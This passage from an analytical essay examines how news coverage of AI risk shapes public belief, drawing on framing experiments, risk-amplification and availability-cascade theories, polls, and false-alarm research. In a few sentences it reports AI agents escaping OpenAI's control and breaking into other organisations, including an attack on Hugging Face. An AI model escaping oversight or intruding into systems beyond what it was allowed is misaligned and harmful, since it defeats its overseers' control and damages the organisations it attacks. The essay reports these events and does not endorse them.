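Other conduct looks less sincere. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and announced his own AI company four months later. Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay. Amodei could reply that he had asked companies to slow down together and that stopping alone would only help less careful rivals. That may be true, but any company can use the same argument to justify continuing.

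OpenAI's position on regulation has moved back and forth. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models. A month later Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to keep its general-purpose systems from automatically counting as high-risk. By 2025, the Washington Post reported, Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters, though such rules could suit a company that would otherwise face stricter ones in some states. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development without adequate safeguards in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

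Many of these executives probably believe the danger is real but will make only limited sacrifices to reduce it. Competition explains that behaviour better than a hoax does. We can't judge the size of the danger from their motives, because sincere people can exaggerate and companies can profit from correct warnings. METR's independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack is better evidence because it describes what the agents did.

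### What coverage exaggerates and what it neglects

We can compare the amount of coverage a danger receives with the harm it has caused, although coverage is not a risk estimate. In Allaham and colleagues' global sample, 18.5% of the articles that mentioned a harm discussed deception and manipulation, especially in politics, while 8.3% mentioned any harm in the category that includes sexual deepfakes. Political deepfakes seem to have done less harm than people feared and sexual deepfakes more, so coverage probably gave too much weight to political deepfakes and too little to sexual ones. Over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency received the least attention of any category in the six-country study.

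News about AI may also make social change look faster than it is. Vestergaard and colleagues found that companies that don't use AI rarely appeared in Danish coverage. Readers who see many firms adopting AI, and almost none struggling with it or doing without it, could reasonably expect both the benefits and the job losses to come sooner than they will.

Long-term dangers short of extinction are easy to neglect because they seldom produce an event to report. Extinction does get attention, in 2.8% of AI articles. That share is hard to call excessive if the median AI researcher's 10% estimate of the risk is about right, but easier if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is closer. Individual stories can still exaggerate the danger, or understate it by treating a serious argument as science fiction.

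The clearest sign of exaggeration is which experts' estimates become news. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, while LEAP's median expert put the chance of a lesser catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. Experts who think disaster is unlikely rarely make news by resigning over the risk, so readers in September 2026 probably heard far more from the most alarmed experts than from those with moderate views.

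## Does media coverage change what people believe?

News coverage can make people think AI is more dangerous, but most measured effects are small. In experiments, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of the harm AI could do but did not much reduce their concern about present harms. Outside experiments, opinion has moved little even after weeks of alarming news. Two older theories, developed with nuclear accidents and toxic waste in mind, explain how coverage could have much larger effects.

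### How a small event becomes a big risk

Some hazards that experts consider minor cause great public alarm and cost a lot of money. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) explained this with the idea from communications theory that each link in a chain can strengthen or weaken a signal.

The process starts with an event, such as an accident or a report of pollution. Scientists, agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends pass on their own versions, keeping some details and dropping others. People interpret what they hear, partly by checking it against the views of those around them, and some then protest, avoid a product or demand regulation. These reactions cause further harm, which can spread to people who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French cheesemakers at first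 celebrated their rivals' trouble, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25%.

Kasperson and colleagues thought a risk was more likely to seem larger in this way if coverage was heavy or dramatic, if experts disagreed in public, or if the subject had frightening associations. The process can also make a risk seem smaller, and their examples include smoking and indoor radon, which kill many people but attracted relatively little public interest. The framework could therefore help explain why people underestimate slow, long-term dangers from AI, which give journalists few events to report.

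The paper, which Slovic co-authored, uses his idea that a small accident can be an important signal. If a company official resigns on grounds of conscience, people may conclude that the managers are hiding something. If waste spreads beyond a dump, they may conclude that nobody is in control. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the escape of OpenAI's agents closely resemble these examples. The framework predicts that both would alarm people far more than the limited damage would suggest, and would also reduce trust in other AI companies.

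Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how a belief can spread largely through repetition. For example, someone who knows little about AI hears other people call it dangerous and assumes they know something she doesn't. When she repeats the warning, the next person has one more reason to believe it. Others join in because they want approval or fear looking callous. As the warning becomes more common, the danger comes to mind more easily and seems more likely. Everyone involved may be acting rationally, because it often makes sense to rely on people who seem better informed, but those who repeat the warning may have no more evidence than the first person did.

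Campaigners, companies and politicians sometimes start these cascades on purpose, for selfish or unselfish reasons. Kuran and Sunstein think a cascade can do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem, or do harm by spreading a mistake. For AI, their theory predicts that concern would rise quickly after a striking event, and that people who know the least would change their minds the most. It also allows for cascades within a single group, which might be one reason why liberals have grown more worried about extinction since 2023 while conservatives have not.

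Neither theory can show that the public overestimates a danger. Critics have long asked what exactly is being amplified, according to an essay from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre. Kasperson and colleagues rejected the idea of a "true" risk that society distorts, so their framework provides no benchmark for calling public fear excessive.

There is some evidence that amplification happens. *Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, found that amplification substantially shaped the events' social and economic consequences. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk it conveyed grew in the retelling.

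For AI, a famous person's statement may be enough to start the process. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020) applied the framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 and found that users mostly associated AI's risks with threats to human existence. This association became popular after the last quarter of 2014, when Musk and Hawking gave their warnings, although no AI disaster had occurred. Twitter users are not typical of the public, though, and few people elsewhere name AI as a cause of extinction unless prompted.

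### What headlines about extinction do

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a well-known example, a 2023 editorial in Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim, which it calls the distraction hypothesis, in three online experiments with 10,800 people.

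Hoes and Gilardi ran the first experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Each participant took part in only one. In each experiment, one group saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, a second saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

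Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The capability ratings ran from 1 to 5 and the others from 1 to 10. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

| Rating | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | +0.28 | +0.25 |
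| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the first row and the +0.18 in the second row remained statistically significant.

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms would have fallen below the control group's. Most rose slightly or stayed about the same, although they had plenty of room to fall, since participants considered immediate harms much more likely than existential ones. The exception was perceived impact, which fell by 0.42 points, narrowly missing significance (P = 0.051 after correction). This drop did not recur in the third experiment, and a simple average of the two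 results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which could be due to chance. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against a large distraction effect from a single reading, but weaker evidence against a small one.

The rise in existential concern was also modest, at about 7% of the scale's range, and is hard to interpret. The capability question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, and Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first experiment that people might be combining likelihood and impact in their answers. Reading about a threat to humanity made people think AI was more capable of causing one, which is different from thinking it more likely to happen in the next ten years.

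The biggest limitation is that people saw five headlines once and answered straight away. Real readers see hundreds of stories over several years, and the effect might build up, wear off or reverse. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* cites a review of longitudinal studies that found the effects of news framing can outlast the first exposure, so some persistence is plausible. The participants came from a paid survey website, and the researchers balanced the samples only for gender and ideology. The participants answered two years before AI agents broke into other organisations, and those break-ins may have made extinction headlines more believable.

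### Distraction in governments and newsrooms

Many critics worry more about what governments, funders and journalists do than about how individuals feel. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. Cigarette makers responded to the threat of regulation by calling for more research, whereas he thinks AI companies flood the debate with potential future risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi leave open whether talk of future risks affects funding or regulators' attention.

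*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks down the critics' argument that talk of extinction increases hype, investment and technology executives' influence, which in turn draw attention away from present harms. The paper casts doubt on whether the talk caused the investment, because the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. According to the paper, it is also unclear why more investment would make people neglect present harms, but executives who resist regulation and propose to regulate themselves could be a distraction.

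Government action in 2023 gives the critics only limited support. In October, five months after the heads of the leading companies signed the statement on extinction, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers' rights as well as catastrophic misuse. The British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park a few days later did focus on extreme risks, and its organisers argued that other bodies were already dealing with the rest. Nobody knows what either government would have done without the warnings, so the hypothesis remains open for institutions.

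### A book talk at Harvard

An hour of argument can shift people's views more than a few headlines can, at least if they chose to attend. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

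*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks down the six-point average rise in the audience's risk estimates by how much people already knew. (The table omits one person who had heard nothing about the subject.)

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
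| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this from Kuran and Sunstein's theory, though good arguments could have the same effect on people who hadn't heard them before. We can learn almost nothing from the ten self-described experts, since only two of them changed their answers. Newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which is a large gain for an hour's discussion of a question on which specialists disagree widely.

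The survey had no control group, and the audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher answer after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. About 180 people attended, but only 89 answered both before and after the talk, and 40 answered only before. If unconvinced people were less likely to answer again, the true average change was smaller. Soares also co-wrote the paper and has an interest in showing that his talks work. The survey shows that some people can change their minds about AI risk in an evening, but not that the change will last a month.

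### Years of news and films

Media coverage seems to affect how risky people think AI is more than how willing they are to use it. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* (Liu and Zhang, August 2026) describes an experiment in which 491 people read about using AI for health advice. Those who read about its dangers saw more risk than those who read about its benefits, but on average they were just as willing to use it. The participants only imagined using such a system, so their answers may not match what they would do when ill.

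Surveys that follow opinion over time find that media habits matter less for AI than for other scientific subjects. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* used a national panel to compare Americans' media habits with their opinions of scientists. Media habits and political ideology together explained 49% of the variation in opinions of climate scientists in 2023. In 2025, they explained 38% of the variation for scientists in general but only 7% for AI scientists. Americans' average opinion of AI scientists stayed about the same between 2024 and 2025.

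The media may still influence beliefs despite these figures. If Fox News and the New York Times cover AI in much the same way, both audiences might become equally worried, and comparing them would miss the effect. Correlations can also overstate media influence. *Attitudes towards AI counseling* cites research in which people who paid more attention to AI content saw greater economic risks, but people who already fear for their jobs may read more about AI.

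Warnings about extinction have not made the public much more active either. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after hundreds of experts signed the 2023 statement and after the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. When they tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least. News stories about harm to individual families may therefore create more demand for regulation than expert warnings about extinction.

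There is less evidence about science fiction. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, specialists complained that Hollywood's stories distract people from what AI can currently do. This is their opinion, and no well-known experiment has measured whether films about robot takeovers raise people's estimates of the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as an example of fiction that drew public attention to a threat. They add that it might be a poor guide to AI because its audience knew about Hiroshima and many older people remembered bombed cities, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

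### Did the news of September 2026 change opinion?

The warnings of September 2026 provide a rough natural test. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share of Americans who saw AI's impact on society as negative rose only from 36% in August to 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September, after Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown. The Straits Times reported that 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

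The poll had a margin of error of three points, but a change between two polls is less certain than either result. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin on the change is roughly four points, so opinion could have moved by anything from a one-point fall to a seven-point rise. The pollsters would have needed about 4,000 people in each poll, instead of 1,277, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of three points.

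Even if the rise was real, the warnings may not have caused it. The midterm campaign was under way, and noise from new data centres was angering people who lived nearby. The comparison also leaves out most of the effect of the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack had already been in the news in July.

Quinnipiac's polls cover a longer period, from March to September, which included both the attack and the warnings. Quinnipiac describes the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 53%, as "little changed" over that period. But this question could easily miss a change in how people see the risk of extinction, because someone might decide that AI threatens humanity and still expect it to help with everyday tasks such as filing a tax return.

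These polls don't show the sudden, widespread change that an availability cascade could produce. They don't rule out a modest rise in overall concern, or a larger rise in concern about extinction alone. Asking the same people about extinction in August and again in October would have been a better test. Many people had also made up their minds by 2023, when concern jumped after ChatGPT's release, so there may have been fewer people left to persuade with each new warning.

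### Is there a limit to how much people can worry?

The distraction hypothesis is easier to believe if people can worry about only so much at once, an idea psychologists call the "finite pool of worry". Elke Weber, who has applied it to climate change, cites a study of Argentine farmers who became less worried about politics when they grew more worried about the weather, even though the political risks had not changed.

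The Covid-19 pandemic allowed a much larger test. A team led by Darrick Evensen surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little evidence that they had become less concerned about climate change. A 2023 study led by Matthew Sisco found that people paid less attention to climate change as they paid more to the pandemic, but that greater worry about the virus didn't reduce their worry about the climate.

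The evidence on AI is similar. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who worry about one danger from AI usually worry about others too. Clearer Thinking's survey found the same pattern, but it compared different people, so it can't rule out that a new fear displaces an old one in the same person. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi tested for this displacement more directly and found little sign of it.

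Newspapers and parliaments have limited attention, because a newspaper has one front page and a parliament has only so many sitting days. If talk of extinction does crowd out present harms, it probably does so in news coverage and parliamentary debate.

### Do false alarms breed disbelief?

People may also stop believing warnings if disaster repeatedly fails to arrive. The best evidence for this "cry wolf" effect comes from weather warnings. A 2009 study by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

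False alarms don't always have this effect. After Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in 1996, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked residents of the Carolinas how they had decided whether to evacuate. An earlier, unnecessary evacuation order had made little difference to whether they left. Perhaps they could see that the earlier storm had been real but had gone elsewhere.

Both older theories suggest that fear can outlast a mistaken alarm. Kasperson and colleagues repeat the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them, and Kuran and Sunstein think that mistaken beliefs can last indefinitely. Public reaction to AI so far fits this better than the cry-wolf effect. Deepfakes did not visibly decide the elections of 2024, yet about 61% of Americans were still concerned about misleading deepfakes in the 2026 midterms. Trippenbach and colleagues report that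 about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI in polls from both 2023 and 2025, even though there were repeated warnings and no catastrophe in between.

Few warnings about AI have been testable so far. A tornado warning can be checked within the hour, but the extinction warnings of 2014 and 2023 gave no date, so nobody could call them false alarms. More recent warnings about the next few years can be publicly proven wrong, and could make people more skeptical if nothing happens.

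The way people phrase a warning may matter too. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people used forecasts to decide whether to treat icy roads. They trusted the forecasts more and made better decisions when the forecasts included the probability of freezing. If the same is true of AI, someone who warns of a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade should lose less trust after ten safe years than someone who said catastrophe was certain.
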